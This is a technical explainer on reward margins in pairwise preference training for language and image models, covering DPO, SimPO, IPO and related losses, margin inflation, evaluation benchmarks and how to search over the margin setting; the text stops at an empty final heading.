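# Reward margins in pairwise preference training: choosing their size and detecting over-optimisation

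## What a margin is in preference training

Preference training adjusts a generative model, such as a chatbot or an image generator, using comparisons between pairs of outputs. A person or another model marks the better output in each pair. A loss function then raises the model's score for the preferred output relative to its score for the rejected one. The margin is the distance between the two scores. Several methods also write a minimum distance into the loss, on the view that a wider separation gives a better model, though whether it does depends largely on which distance is meant.

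### Preference pairs and the Bradley-Terry model

An annotator compares two answers to the prompt "Why is the sky blue?" Answer A is that air molecules scatter blue light more strongly than red. Answer B is that the sky reflects the sea. The annotator prefers A, and the dataset gains an entry containing the prompt, A as the preferred answer and B as the rejected one. The entry doesn't record how much better A was.

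To turn such choices into numbers, most methods assume the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It gives each answer a hidden score, the reward r, and makes the probability of a preference depend on the difference between two rewards:

P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here σ is the logistic function. A reward difference of 0 gives even odds, a difference of 1 gives A a 73% chance of winning, 3 gives 95% and 6 gives 99.8%. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* points out that adding the same constant to every reward changes none of these probabilities. Comparisons can therefore determine the difference between the rewards of A and B but not the level of either, which causes much of the trouble with margins.

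### The reference model, β and the DPO loss

In the older procedure, developers first trained a separate reward model on the pairs and then used reinforcement learning to make the language model produce answers with high reward. They also kept a frozen copy of the starting model, the reference model, and charged a penalty for moving away from it. The quantity to maximise was:

average reward − β × KL(trained model ‖ reference model)

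Here p denotes the trained model's probabilities and p₀ the reference model's (papers usually use π with a subscript). The KL divergence is the average of log p(y) − log p₀(y) over the answers y that the trained model produces. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as their probabilities diverge. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty: it keeps the model among the kinds of answer on which the reward model is accurate, and it prevents a collapse onto a few high-reward answers. The factor β sets how heavily a given divergence is penalised.

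This maximisation has an exact solution. The best model gives each answer a probability proportional to p₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β). Solving for r shows that the reward equals β·[log p(y) − log p₀(y)] plus a term that depends on the prompt alone, and that term cancels as soon as one subtracts the reward of B from the reward of A. So a separate reward model is unnecessary. The trained model's own probabilities, set against the reference model's, already define an implicit reward, and Rafailov and colleagues put it straight into the Bradley-Terry formula. The result is the loss of direct preference optimization (DPO):

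DPO loss = −log σ( β·[log p(A) − log p₀(A)] − β·[log p(B) − log p₀(B)] )

The whole expression inside σ is the learned margin. Invented numbers for the two answers illustrate how it behaves. Answer B starts out more probable because it is short and repeats a common misconception.

| | Answer A (preferred) | Answer B (rejected) |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability under the reference model | −60 | −40 |
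| Log-probability after training | −55 | −50 |
| Change | +5 | −10 |
| Implicit reward at β = 0.1 | +0.5 | −1.0 |

Before training, the two models are identical, so the learned margin is 0 and the loss is 0.69. After training, the margin is 0.5 − (−1.0) = 1.5 and the loss has dropped to 0.20. Yet B, at −50, is still about 150 times as probable as A, at −55. The DPO loss falls when A improves over B relative to the reference model, so it can be low while the model still favours the rejected answer. According to *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026), when the reference model disfavours the preferred answer, DPO in effect trains towards a negative target margin. In *SimPO*, Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) checked the training pairs of a DPO model and found that the preferred answer had the higher average log-probability per token in only about half of them.

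Each training step raises the log-probability of A and lowers that of B, with a weight that depends on how wrongly the implicit reward orders the pair. The weight is β·σ(−margin). The factor σ(−margin) starts at 0.5, falls to 0.18 at a margin of 1.5 and is below 0.01 at a margin of 5, but it never reaches zero. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could make the language model degenerate.

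A smaller β permits more drift from the reference model for the same reward. Suppose A's true reward is 3 higher than B's, but the reference model gives A a log-probability 20 lower than B's. At the exact optimum with β = 0.1, the log-probability difference shifts by 3/0.1 = 30, from −20 to +10, making A about 22,000 times as probable as B. With β = 0.5, the shift is only 6, so B remains far more probable.

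### Three quantities under one name

In the example, the learned margin is 1.5. Authors use "reward margin" for this number and two others, and the three can differ.

One is the target margin γ, a constant that the developer subtracts inside the loss, which becomes −log σ(learned margin − γ). With γ = 1, the pair above has a loss of 0.47 instead of 0.20, as though A and B had moved only 0.5 apart. The model and the answers are the same, but the model now needs a larger learned margin to reach the same loss. The idea is as old as DPO. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) lists a contemporary method, SLiC-HF, whose loss contains a margin constant δ with the same purpose.

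The other is the reward gap of the data. Suppose an outside reward model scores A at 4 and B at 1. The gap is 3, and neither training nor the choice of γ changes it. So the same pair has a target margin of 1, a learned margin of 1.5 and a reward gap of 3.

The two margins can also have opposite signs on real pairs. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, give an example in which the reward model scored one answer 6.2 higher, while the language model's own score was 5.5 higher for the other. They used a length-averaged log-probability as the language model's score because DPO's implicit reward is zero for every answer before training. The answer that the language model scored higher was the correct one.

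Huang and colleagues note that at the exact optimum, the learned margin (the difference in implicit reward) equals the difference in true reward, so in theory training should stop widening the sky pair's margin at 3. If a hundred annotators had compared the two answers and 95 had chosen A, the loss on the five dissenting labels would grow with the margin, and the average loss would be lowest at a margin of about 3. But ordinary preference data have a single label per pair, so the loss keeps falling as the margin grows.

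"A larger margin helps" is thus a different claim for each quantity:

- For the target margin it is a claim about a setting. One tests it by training on the same data with several values of γ and comparing the finished models.
- For the learned margin it is a claim about a reading taken during training. The reading also climbs with more steps or a higher learning rate, so a high value is weak evidence unless somebody has judged the outputs separately.
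- For the reward gap it is a claim about which pairs to collect or keep. Huang and colleagues describe two selection rules with published support, one favouring pairs with a large gap according to a reward model, the other favouring pairs with a small margin according to the language model itself. The same pair can be good data by one rule and poor data by the other.

Evidence for one of these claims does not carry over to another, and the claims are easy to confuse because sources use "margin" for different quantities. *LSC-DPO* (2026) uses "preference margin" for the difference before multiplication by β, which would be 15 for the sky pair, and "scaled" margin for the difference after it, which would be 1.5. The training library TRL records "rewards/margins", which is the learned margin with β included, according to Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer* page. In Hugging Face's older *TRL documentation*,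 which describes a tool for training reward models, "margin" is a column that the user adds to the dataset and the tool uses in the loss, so it is a target. Comparing two published margins requires knowing who computed each one, whether it includes β, and whether it existed before training.

### Images: denoising error in place of log-probability

For a language model, the log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. There is no equivalent sum for a diffusion model, the usual kind of image generator, because it starts from random noise and removes it over many steps, and countless paths could lead to the same image. One can instead measure denoising error by mixing a known amount of noise into a finished image, having the network predict that noise, and computing the squared difference between the predicted and actual noise.

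Wallace and colleagues built Diffusion-DPO on this measurement. As *Beyond Binary Preference* (2026) sets out, the derivation replaces the unobtainable probability of the image with a bound over the whole denoising path, then approximates that path by noise levels drawn at random. For the noise model in common use, the log-probability ratio at each step reduces to a difference of errors. With e for the trained model's error and e₀ for the reference model's:

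Diffusion-DPO loss = −log σ( β′·{ [e₀(A) − e(A)] − [e₀(B) − e(B)] } )

An image has a high implicit reward when the trained model reconstructs it with less error than the reference model does. Suppose A and B are now two images for a prompt that calls for a picture explaining why the sky is blue. The reference model's error is 0.100 on both images, while the trained model's error is 0.096 on A and 0.111 on B. The expression in braces is 0.004 − (−0.011) = 0.015, and with β′ = 100 the learned margin is again 1.5.

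Errors of 0.104 on A and 0.119 on B would give the same 1.5. In that case the model has become worse at reconstructing both images, and the margin has grown only because the error on B rose more. *Diffusion-SDPO* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports this pattern in actual training.

I write β′ for the factor in front of the errors because papers define it differently. It is βT in *BideDPO* (2025), where T is the number of noise levels, and β/2 in *ColorFLUX* (2026). The same β is therefore 2T times as strong in *BideDPO* as in *ColorFLUX*, and a reported value is hard to interpret without the paper's formula. Newer image generators often learn a velocity, the direction from noise towards the image, instead of the noise itself. For these, *ColorFLUX* uses the same loss but replaces the noise error with the velocity error and varies β with the noise level.

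### How researchers judge the outputs

None of the three margins measures whether answers or images have improved. Researchers need a judgement from outside the training loss to measure that, and they mostly use automatic ratings because human ratings are slow and expensive.

For text, papers in this literature most often report the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2. The evaluated model and a baseline, GPT-4 Turbo, answer 805 instructions, and GPT-4 Turbo also judges the answers. Language-model judges tend to favour long answers, so Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, fitted a logistic regression that predicts each verdict from the identity of the model, the difference in length and the difficulty of the instruction. They then set the length term to zero and recalculated the win rate. When they told the baseline model to be concise or detailed,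 its raw win rate against its own standard answers ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%, while the corrected rate ranged from 41.9% to 51.6%. The correction also raised the correlation with the ranking on Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors vote between two anonymous models, from 0.94 to 0.98. The corrected rate is still somewhat sensitive to length. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) reports that length instructions alone could move one model's corrected rate between 23% and 29%. Papers often also report two other benchmarks that use a GPT-4 model as judge. Arena-Hard has 500 technical queries and gives a win rate, and MT-Bench has 80 questions and grades answers from 1 to 10.

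For images the usual scorers are small models trained on human ratings or choices:

- PickScore comes from Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023), in *Pick-a-Pic*, who collected choices between two images from users of a web application.
- ImageReward comes from Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *ImageReward*, who trained it on about 137,000 expert comparisons.
- The Human Preference Score (HPS) has had several versions; *Human Preference Score v2* (2023) introduced the one most papers use.
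- The aesthetic score rates beauty without regard to the prompt, as *Disagreement-Aware Distribution Matching Distillation for Few-Step Diffusion Models* (2026) notes.

*HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025) compares scorers on how often each picks the image that people picked and how well its ranking of generators matches the human ranking.

| Scorer | Accuracy on Pick-a-Pic pairs | Accuracy on HPDv3 pairs | Rank correlation across generators |
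|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic score | 56.8% | 59.9% | 0.76 |
| ImageReward | 61.1% | 58.6% | 0.77 |
| PickScore | 70.5% | 65.6% | 0.81 |
| HPS v2 | 63.8% | 65.3% | 0.87 |
| HPS v3 | 72.8% | 76.9% | 0.94 |

Ma and colleagues built HPDv3 and trained HPS v3 on it, which partly explains that scorer's lead there. On Pick-a-Pic, where ties earn half a point, random guessing reaches 56.8%, the same as the aesthetic score. People do not do much better than the scorers. Kirstain and colleagues measured 68.0% for human experts on the same task, and Xu and colleagues' annotators agreed with one another 65.3% of the time.

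The scorers rank generators better than they rank single images, because random mistakes average out over many prompts, though shared biases do not. *Follow-Your-Preference++* (2026) describes an image-repair model that produced glaring light, crowded detail and unnaturally vivid colour after training on HPS v2's preferences. It also found that PickScore leaned towards dim, simple and muted pictures. Ma and colleagues, however, got oversaturated images when they used PickScore to select the best picture over repeated rounds. PickScore's bias is hard to correct for because its direction changes with the set-up.

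ImageReward is also a reward model like any other, trained with the Bradley-Terry loss from the start of this section. Developers use such scorers both to label training pairs and to grade the trained model. When the same scorer is used for both, a rising grade may show only that the model has learned the scorer's biases.

Rafailov and colleagues ended their paper by asking how over-optimisation would appear in DPO. Over-optimisation occurs when the training objective keeps improving while real quality falls. For someone about to start a run, this means deciding how large the margin should be and how to tell when it has become too large.

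## How a target margin changes the loss and the trained model

Write m for the learned margin of a pair. With a target margin γ, the loss on that pair is

loss = −log σ(m − γ)

This is the DPO loss curve shifted right by γ. The shift changes how strongly each pair influences the model's updates, and therefore how far the learned margin grows. The loss does not enforce a minimum distance between the two outputs, though developers often describe γ that way.

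### Which pairs drive the training

The slope of the loss with respect to m is −σ(γ − m), so the target margin raises a pair's weight in a training step from σ(−m) in plain DPO to σ(γ − m). Meng and colleagues derive the same weight for their method SimPO, whose reward is β times the average log-probability per token and uses no reference model.

| Learned margin m | Weight at γ = 0 | Weight at γ = 1 | Weight at γ = 3 |
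|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (wrong order) | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.27 |

The weights rise in every row, but by different proportions. Going from γ = 0 to γ = 3 multiplies the weight of the pair at m = 4 by 15, but raises the weight of the wrongly ordered pair by only a third. The wrongly ordered pair has about 41 times the weight of the well-separated one at γ = 0, and less than 4 times at γ = 3. A larger γ therefore shifts the balance of training from correcting mistakes towards widening the margins of pairs the model already orders correctly. These proportions matter more than the overall rise in the weights, because the usual optimiser, Adam, rescales gradients and largely cancels a uniform increase.

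The loss and the weight fall smoothly as m passes γ, and neither ever reaches zero. At m = γ the loss is 0.69 and the weight is 0.5, the same values that plain DPO has before its first step. At m = γ + 3 both are about 0.05. For well-separated pairs the weight is close to e^(γ − m), so raising γ from 0 to 3 multiplies it by up to e³, or about 20. If each step moved the margin by an amount proportional to the weight, the margin would grow over a long run like γ plus the logarithm of the number of steps, and raising γ from 0 to 3 would widen it about as much as training for 20 times as many steps. This is only a rough guide, because real networks share parameters between pairs. It suggests that γ, the learning rate and the length of the run partly substitute for one another, so changing two of them at once makes a result hard to interpret.

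### How a target margin inflates the learned one

The example of the hundred annotators showed that the DPO loss has its minimum at a finite margin only when some labels disagree. The same is true with a target margin, so we can use a contested pair to calculate exactly what γ does. This calculation is original to this report.

Suppose that a quarter of annotators reverse the order of A and B. In their records B is the preferred output, so the learned margin has the opposite sign, and the average loss is

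¾ × [−log σ(m − γ)] + ¼ × [−log σ(−m − γ)]

Setting the slope to zero gives 3σ(γ − m) = σ(γ + m), and solving for m gives

e^m = e^γ + √(e^(2γ) + 3)

At γ = 0 the right-hand side is 1 + 2 = 3, so the best-fitting margin is ln 3 ≈ 1.10. That is exactly the margin at which the Bradley-Terry model predicts a 75% preference for A. At γ = 1 the best fit is about 1.78, which would correspond to 86%, and at γ = 3 it is about 3.70, or 98%. The annotators have not changed their minds in any of these cases. The same method works for other levels of agreement:

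| Share of annotators who prefer A | Best m at γ = 0 | Best m at γ = 1 | Best m at γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 55% | 0.20 | 0.37 | 1.55 |
| 75% | 1.10 | 1.78 | 3.70 |
| 95% | 2.94 | 3.90 | 5.89 |

A target margin causes margin inflation, which is growth of the learned margin beyond what the preference data support. The margin grows most, proportionally, for the pairs people are least sure about. With a target of γ = 3, a pair with a 55% majority ends up with a larger margin than a pair with a 75% majority has without a target. Most datasets hold only one label per pair, so in practice these percentages describe groups of similar pairs that the model cannot tell apart. In a 75% group, a quarter of the pairs carry the wrong label.

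Reward accuracy is the share of held-out pairs in which the preferred output has the higher implicit reward. It does not detect inflation, because the two rewards stay in the correct order throughout. In their SimPO runs, Meng and colleagues found that reward accuracy kept rising with γ, while the win rate rose and then fell. A larger γ also spread the learned margins more widely and lowered the log-probability of the preferred outputs.

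The inflation arises because σ(m − γ) is no longer a consistent probability. With m = 0 and γ = 1, the formula gives A a 27% chance of beating B and B a 27% chance of beating A, which leaves 46% unaccounted for. Meng and colleagues note that such a constant is known as the home advantage in the statistics of paired comparisons. In a football model, however, the home team is known before the match, whereas the handicap in preference training depends on the result, because it always applies to the output the annotator preferred.

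### Losses with a finite target

Two other losses do contain a point at which the pressure to widen a pair ends. Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *SLiC-HF*, used a hinge, a loss that falls in a straight line and is then flat at zero:

SLiC-HF loss = max(0, δ − [log p(A) − log p(B)]) − λ·log p(y)

The loss gives the same weight to every pair whose margin is below the threshold δ, and no weight to pairs above it. The margin is the difference between the raw log-probabilities of the two whole outputs, without a reference model. The last term keeps the model close to its starting point, where y is a good answer to the same prompt and λ sets the term's strength. With the paper's threshold of 1, training would widen a pair's margin until the preferred output was 2.7 times as probable as the rejected one. The sky pair from the previous section, with log-probabilities after DPO training of −55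 for the preferred output and −50 for the rejected one, would still have a hinge loss of 6 and full weight, although its DPO loss is only 0.20.

Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, proposed a squared error around a fixed target and called the method identity preference optimization (IPO):

IPO loss = (h − 1/(2τ))²

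Here h is the learned margin before multiplication by β, which is 15 for the sky pair, and τ plays the part of β. The factor ½ comes from using every record twice. A record sets a target of 1/τ when read as "A against B" and 0 when read as "B against A", so the average of the two squared errors is lowest halfway between, at 1/(2τ). At τ = 0.1 the target is 5, so IPO would push the sky pair back from 15 towards 5. Rho (2025) observes in *Margin Adaptive DPO* that this amounts to a uniform target of ½ once h is multiplied by β. Compared with DPO, the signal is stronger for pairs with a smaller true reward difference and weaker for pairs with a larger one.

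The losses also respond differently to disagreement. The table extends the report's own calculation, with each loss measured on its own scale.

| Loss | Best margin if all labels agree | Best margin if a quarter are reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic, γ = 0 | No limit | 1.10 |
| Logistic, γ = 1 | No limit | 1.78 |
| Hinge, δ = 1 | Anything from 1 upwards | 1 |
| Squared error, target 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

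When annotators disagree about a pair, only the logistic loss without a target and the squared error give it a margin that reflects how much they disagree. The hinge loss gives it a margin of δ however slim the majority.

Pulling pairs back to the target can make the trained model worse. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ξ-DPO*, trained Llama 3 8B, a model from 2024, with a squared error around a target margin. They defined the margin as the difference between the preferred and rejected answers' average log-probabilities, divided by the absolute value of their sum. The length-controlled win rate was 57.5% when the loss left pairs beyond the target almost alone. It was 21.7% when the loss pulled them back, slightly below the 24.0% of the model before training. In that second run, the rewards of preferred answers fell while those of rejected answers rose. IPO, which is also two-sided, reached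 40.6% in their comparison on the same data, against 51.9% for DPO. A two-sided loss therefore doesn't always fail, but whether the loss pulls pairs back can matter more than the target's exact value.

A finite threshold also does not guarantee stable outputs. When Zhao and colleagues trained directly on human comparisons of other models' summaries, the loss fell as expected, but the summaries kept getting longer. They had to use a separate ranking model to choose an intermediate checkpoint. They did not have this problem when they trained on pairs sampled from their own model.

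### Does a finite target preserve the KL penalty?

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues designed IPO to fix a weakness in DPO. Suppose every annotator prefers A to B. The Bradley-Terry formula gives a probability of 1 only if the reward difference is infinite, so the exact optimum gives B a probability of zero. An infinite reward divided by any β is still infinite, so the KL penalty has no effect on this pair, however large its weight β.

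Small groups of annotators often agree unanimously, even though the wider population rarely does. If 80% of people prefer A, three annotators will all choose A about half the time, and if a dataset has only one label per pair, every pair looks unanimous. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues say this is less of a problem for older pipelines with a separate reward model, because developers regularise the reward model and its scores stay finite.

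The simplest example in the IPO paper has two possible answers, equally likely under the reference model, with A always preferred. DPO's optimum gives A a probability of 1 at every τ, while IPO's gives it σ(1/(2τ)), which is 51% at τ = 10, 62% at τ = 1 and 99.3% at τ = 0.1. The penalty for moving away from the reference model therefore still has an effect under IPO. Simulations with three possible answers and one label for each pair showed the same pattern after 18,000 steps. These are very small problems, and the paper leaves tests on language models to later work.

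Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Explicit Preference Optimization* that, with a single label per pair, the model that minimises the DPO loss does not depend on the reference model for any β, whereas IPO's solution does. DPO models still resemble their reference models in practice, which Hu and colleagues attribute to constraints outside the loss, such as early stopping and weight decay. Adding γ to DPO leaves the optimum at infinity, so the margin grows larger before the run ends, and only the limits on the run keep it finite.

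IPO's target margin does not stop both answers from becoming less likely. Jiang, Huang and Wei (2024), in *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling*, observe that the DPO and IPO losses depend only on the ratio of the two answers' probabilities, so multiplying both probabilities by the same factor changes neither loss. If the log-probabilities of the sky pair fell from −55 and −50 to −65 and −60, the learned margin would still be 1.5, but each answer would be about 22,000 times less likely. The lost probability would have gone to answers that nobody compared.

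Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that their proof that IPO has a unique solution requires the training data to cover every output the reference model can produce. For example, if three possible answers are equally likely under the reference model, the data cover only the first two, and τ = 1, then probabilities of 0.415, 0.252 and 0.333 minimise the loss, and so do 0.050, 0.030 and 0.920. A language model can produce so many different answers that the data never come close to full coverage.

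The objection is algebraically correct, and it applies equally to DPO with a target margin. No value of the margin, and no loss built on the margin alone, can rule out the drift. But the algebra doesn't show that training will drift this way, since a run starts at the reference model and usually ends soon after. Jiang and colleagues respond by adding a separate term that raises the likelihood of the reference model's training data. The last term of the SLiC-HF loss serves the same purpose.

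### Converting γ between methods

The size of a target margin is meaningful only relative to the score from which the loss subtracts it. In SimPO, the expression inside σ is β × (difference in average log-probability per token) − γ, which is zero when the difference equals γ/β. With β = 2 and γ = 1, that difference is 0.5 nats (natural-log units) per token, so the preferred answer's tokens are about e^0.5 ≈ 1.65 times as probable, on geometric average, as the rejected answer's.

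Suppose that answer A in the sky pair has 30 tokens and answer B has 20. Before training both average −2.0 per token. After training A averages −1.83 and B −2.5, a difference of 0.67, so SimPO's learned margin at β = 2 is 1.33. DPO's was 1.5 at β = 0.1. The similarity is a coincidence, since the two numbers measure different things. For answers of 200 tokens the differences between methods become plain:

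| Loss and settings | Difference at the target | Total over a 200-token answer | Relative to a reference model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO with γ = 1, β = 0.1 | 10 nats per answer | 10 nats | Yes |
| SimPO with γ = 1, β = 2 | 0.5 nats per token | 100 nats | No |
| SLiC-HF with δ = 1 | 1 nat per answer | 1 nat | No |
| IPO with τ = 0.1 | 5 nats per answer | 5 nats | Yes |

A margin of 1 can therefore mean anything from 1 to 100 nats, and in half of these cases it is measured from the reference model's preference instead of from zero. The conversion matters even within one method. Across four set-ups, Meng and colleagues chose γ between 0.3 and 1.6 with β at 2 or 2.5. Dividing γ by β gives margins between 0.12 and 0.8 nats per token.

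The ratio γ/β does not fully describe the effect of a target margin. Setting β = 2 and γ = 1 gives a target of 0.5 nats per token, as does setting β = 10 and γ = 5. But a pair that is already 1 nat apart has a weight of 0.27 with the first settings and 0.007 with the second. As β rises at a fixed ratio, the logistic loss approaches a hinge and well-separated pairs stop contributing to training. Fan and colleagues therefore describe β as a hidden filter, and note that changing it also changes the effective strength of a fixed γ. Comparing two target margins therefore requires both β and γ, as well as the definition of the reward.

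Comparing values of γ can mislead when β differs, as one of Fan and colleagues' own experiments shows. They trained Pythia 2.8B, a small older model, with SimPO at γ = 6, 3 and 1, using β = 2 for pairs with a small gap between the two answers and β = 10 for pairs with a large gap. The win rates were 3.2%, 46.9% and 49.5% on the low-gap pairs, and 31.5%, 30.7% and 30.2% on the high-gap pairs. Fan and colleagues read this as evidence that low-gap data are far more sensitive to γ. The data may well matter, but this experiment can't separate their effect from that of β. In nats per token, the targets (γ/β) were 3, 1.5 and 0.5 for the low-gap runs and 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 for the high-gap runs. The one run that collapsed had the target of 3, at which each token of the preferred answer is on average 20 times as probable as a token of the other answer, and no high-gap run had a target near that.

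### γ as a substitute for the reference model

SimPO has a target margin and no reference model, while DPO has a reference model and no target margin. The two are more alike than they look. Write a(y) for the average log-probability per token under the trained model and a₀(y) for the same average under the reference model. A length-averaged version of DPO has this expression inside σ:

β·[a(A) − a(B)] − β·[a₀(A) − a₀(B)]

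SimPO has β·[a(A) − a(B)] − γ. The expressions coincide when

γ = β·[a₀(A) − a₀(B)]

A constant γ thus stands in for the reference model's preference between the two outputs. Setting γ = 1 and β = 2 is equivalent to DPO with an imaginary reference model whose average log-probability is 0.5 nats per token higher for the preferred output in every pair. For the sky pair, the real reference model's preference is 0 because both answers average −2.0 under it.

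Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaDPO*, present this result and call the imaginary model a uniform distribution over the vocabulary. The algebra is correct, but a uniform model gives every token the same probability, so both averages would be equal and γ would have to be 0. The equivalence also holds only one pair at a time, because no single model could supply the same positive γ for every pair. If a model favoured A over B by 0.5 and B over C by 0.5, it would have to favour A over C by 1.0, but SimPO uses 0.5 for that pair too.

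In *Continued musing on DPO*, Cho treats DPO's reference term as a margin that varies with the input. Where the reference model ranks the pair correctly, the trained model has to match or exceed a positive gap. Where the reference model is wrong, the required gap is negative, as described above. DPO therefore requires least where the reference model is most wrong, whereas a constant γ sets the same requirement for every pair. Cho adds that a model that starts as a copy of its reference has almost nothing to learn. This is true of the hinge loss Cho analyses, which starts at zero, but not of the logistic loss, which starts at 0.69 with the gradient at half its maximum weight.

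Replacing the reference model's log-probability gap between preferred and rejected answers with a constant margin loses little if that gap is a poor guide to which answer is better. Wu and colleagues tracked the gap during training and found that it fluctuated at random, which suggests that it carried little information about the preference. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* likewise recommends a constant margin when the reference model gives the two outputs roughly equal probability. But the reference model has also learned what fluent text looks like, and its term in the loss ties the trained model to that starting point. SimPO omits this term. Meng and colleagues rely on a low learning rate and varied data to keep the model close to its starting point, and acknowledge that without an explicit constraint a model could in principle reach a low loss while its outputs degenerate.

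A developer can also keep both terms. *AlphaPO* (2025) derives that adding a reference model to SimPO turns the constant into a margin that differs from pair to pair, equal to the reference model's gap plus γ. For the sky pair, the reference model's log-probability gap is −20, which is also the gap required under ordinary DPO. With β = 0.1, a target of γ = 1 adds 10 nats and raises the required gap to −10, at which B is still about 22,000 times as probable as A. The two answers are equally likely at the target only when γ = 2. On a pair that the reference model already ranked correctly by 20 nats, the same γ = 2 would raise the required gap to 40.

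## Choosing one margin for all pairs

A constant target margin, γ, is a single number, so a developer can choose it by training the same model with several values and comparing the results. In published experiments, adding γ has changed the length-controlled win rate by between −4 and +5 percentage points. The learning rate and the quality of the labels have often mattered more. The search should therefore include a run with no margin and keep the other settings fixed.

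### A search that starts at zero

1. Fix the data, the definition of the reward, the batch size and the number of passes through the data. Choose β and the learning rate with γ = 0.
2. Train with several values of γ at that β. For a reward based on the average log-probability per token, targets (γ/β) of 0, 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8 nats per token cover most of the values that have worked in published runs. At β = 2 this means γ = 0, 0.2, 0.6, 1 and 1.6, and at β = 10 it means 0, 1, 3, 5 and 8.
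3. Generate answers to the same held-out prompts with every finished model, using the same sampling settings. Compare the answers with a judge that did not label the training pairs. Also test an ability that the preference data barely cover, such as arithmetic.
4. Repeat the run at zero and the best run with new random seeds.
5. Retune the learning rate for both, then keep the smallest margin whose results are indistinguishable from the best.

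The last step prefers a small margin because of the inflation described above. A larger γ should earn its place through better outputs.

*Pre-DPO* (2025) describes a similar search in two stages. For SimPO, it fixes the learning rate at 6 × 10⁻⁷ and tries two values of β with six of γ, then tests four other learning rates with the two best combinations, for 20 runs in total. The smallest γ it tries is 0.3, as in Meng and colleagues' search, so neither search tested a model without a margin.

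### Why β and the learning rate come first

The best β varies a lot between set-ups. Meng and colleagues got better results from a small β on Mistral-Base, a Mistral 7B model they fine-tuned themselves, but found β = 10 better in some other set-ups, including Llama 3 8B Instruct. Fan and colleagues reprint DPO results in which raising β from 0.1 to 0.5 lowered the win rate from 43% to 33% on pairs with a small gap between the answers, but raised it from 7% to 31% on pairs with a large gap. A developer who changes β and γ together could easily attribute an effect of this size to the margin when β caused it.

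Fan and colleagues' experiment on Pythia 2.8B, described above, has this problem because β differed between the low-gap and high-gap runs. But the low-gap runs all used the same β, so they give a rough upper limit for the search. A target of 3 nats per token ruined the model, while a target of 1.5 lowered its score by only 2.5 points compared with 0.5.

The learning rate needs at least as much care. *Towards Improved Preference Optimization Pipeline* (2024) calls DPO, IPO and SimPO extremely sensitive to it. Meng and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B Instruct with SimPO at three learning rates and also tested the models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems:

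| Learning rate | Length-controlled win rate | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 26.0% | 78.5% |
| 4 × 10⁻⁷ | 38.8% | 77.9% |
| 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 44.6% | 77.0% |
| 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 53.7% | 57.4% |

The highest learning rate gave the best chat results but lowered the mathematics score by 20 points, so the third step of the search includes a second kind of test. Gemma 2 9B was less sensitive to the learning rate. Values from 6 × 10⁻⁷ to 1 × 10⁻⁶ all gave win rates between 71.0% and 72.4%, with little change in GSM8K.

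Developers who can do only a few runs sometimes skip the sweep over γ. *Dr. SoW* (2024) fixed γ/β at 0.3, after finding that the ratio had little effect on the final model, and searched over the learning rate and β instead. This is a sensible way to save runs, as long as one run still uses γ = 0.

### What γ contributed to SimPO

The best-known evidence for a constant margin is a 2024 ablation in which Meng and colleagues set the margin γ to zero on two models. One was Mistral-Instruct, the publicly released chat version of Mistral 7B.

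| | Mistral-Base | Mistral-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen γ and β | 1.6 and 2.0 | 0.3 and 2.5 |
| Target in nats per token | 0.8 | 0.12 |
| Length-controlled win rate with γ | 21.5% | 32.1% |
| Length-controlled win rate at γ = 0 | 16.8% | 30.9% |
| Arena-Hard win rate with γ | 16.6% | 21.0% |
| Arena-Hard win rate at γ = 0 | 11.7% | 20.5% |

The margin added almost 5 points on both benchmarks for Mistral-Base, but about 1 point or less for Mistral-Instruct. The γ chosen for Mistral-Instruct was the smallest value in the search, so the runs with and without the margin had nearly the same loss, and a small difference is expected. The models also learned from different data, Mistral-Base from the public dataset UltraFeedback and Mistral-Instruct from pairs of its own answers, so the ablation can't separate the effect of the starting model from that of the data. Meng and colleagues don't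 describe a separate search over β and the learning rate for γ = 0, so the comparison may overstate the margin's benefit.

A further pair of runs lets us check the previous section's finding that γ can stand in for a reference model. Meng and colleagues trained a length-averaged version of DPO, which has a reference model but no γ. On Mistral-Base it reached 21.0%, almost the same as SimPO with its margin, so adding either a reference model or a margin raised the score by more than 4 points over SimPO at γ = 0. On Mistral-Instruct, however, length-averaged DPO scored only 21.7%, far below SimPO with or without a margin. Using a constant margin instead of a reference model can therefore give a similar benefit in one set-up and avoid a loss in another, although β also differed between these methods.

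Adding γ to ordinary DPO did not help. The win rate barely changed on Mistral-Base (15.1% to 15.2%) and fell on Mistral-Instruct (26.8% to 23.0%). Meng and colleagues say this is because DPO's reference model already gives each pair its own margin. Zero is therefore the natural default for γ in DPO.

The SimPO paper recommends β between 2.0 and 2.5 and γ between 0.5 and 1.5. Two of the four γ values it used, 0.3 and 1.6, lie outside that range, and the same team later used β = 10 and γ = 3 for a Llama 3 model. The advice generalises better as the ratio γ/β, which is the target margin in nats per token. The recommended ranges give targets between 0.2 and 0.75, and the later setting gives 0.3.

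### Judging the runs by their outputs

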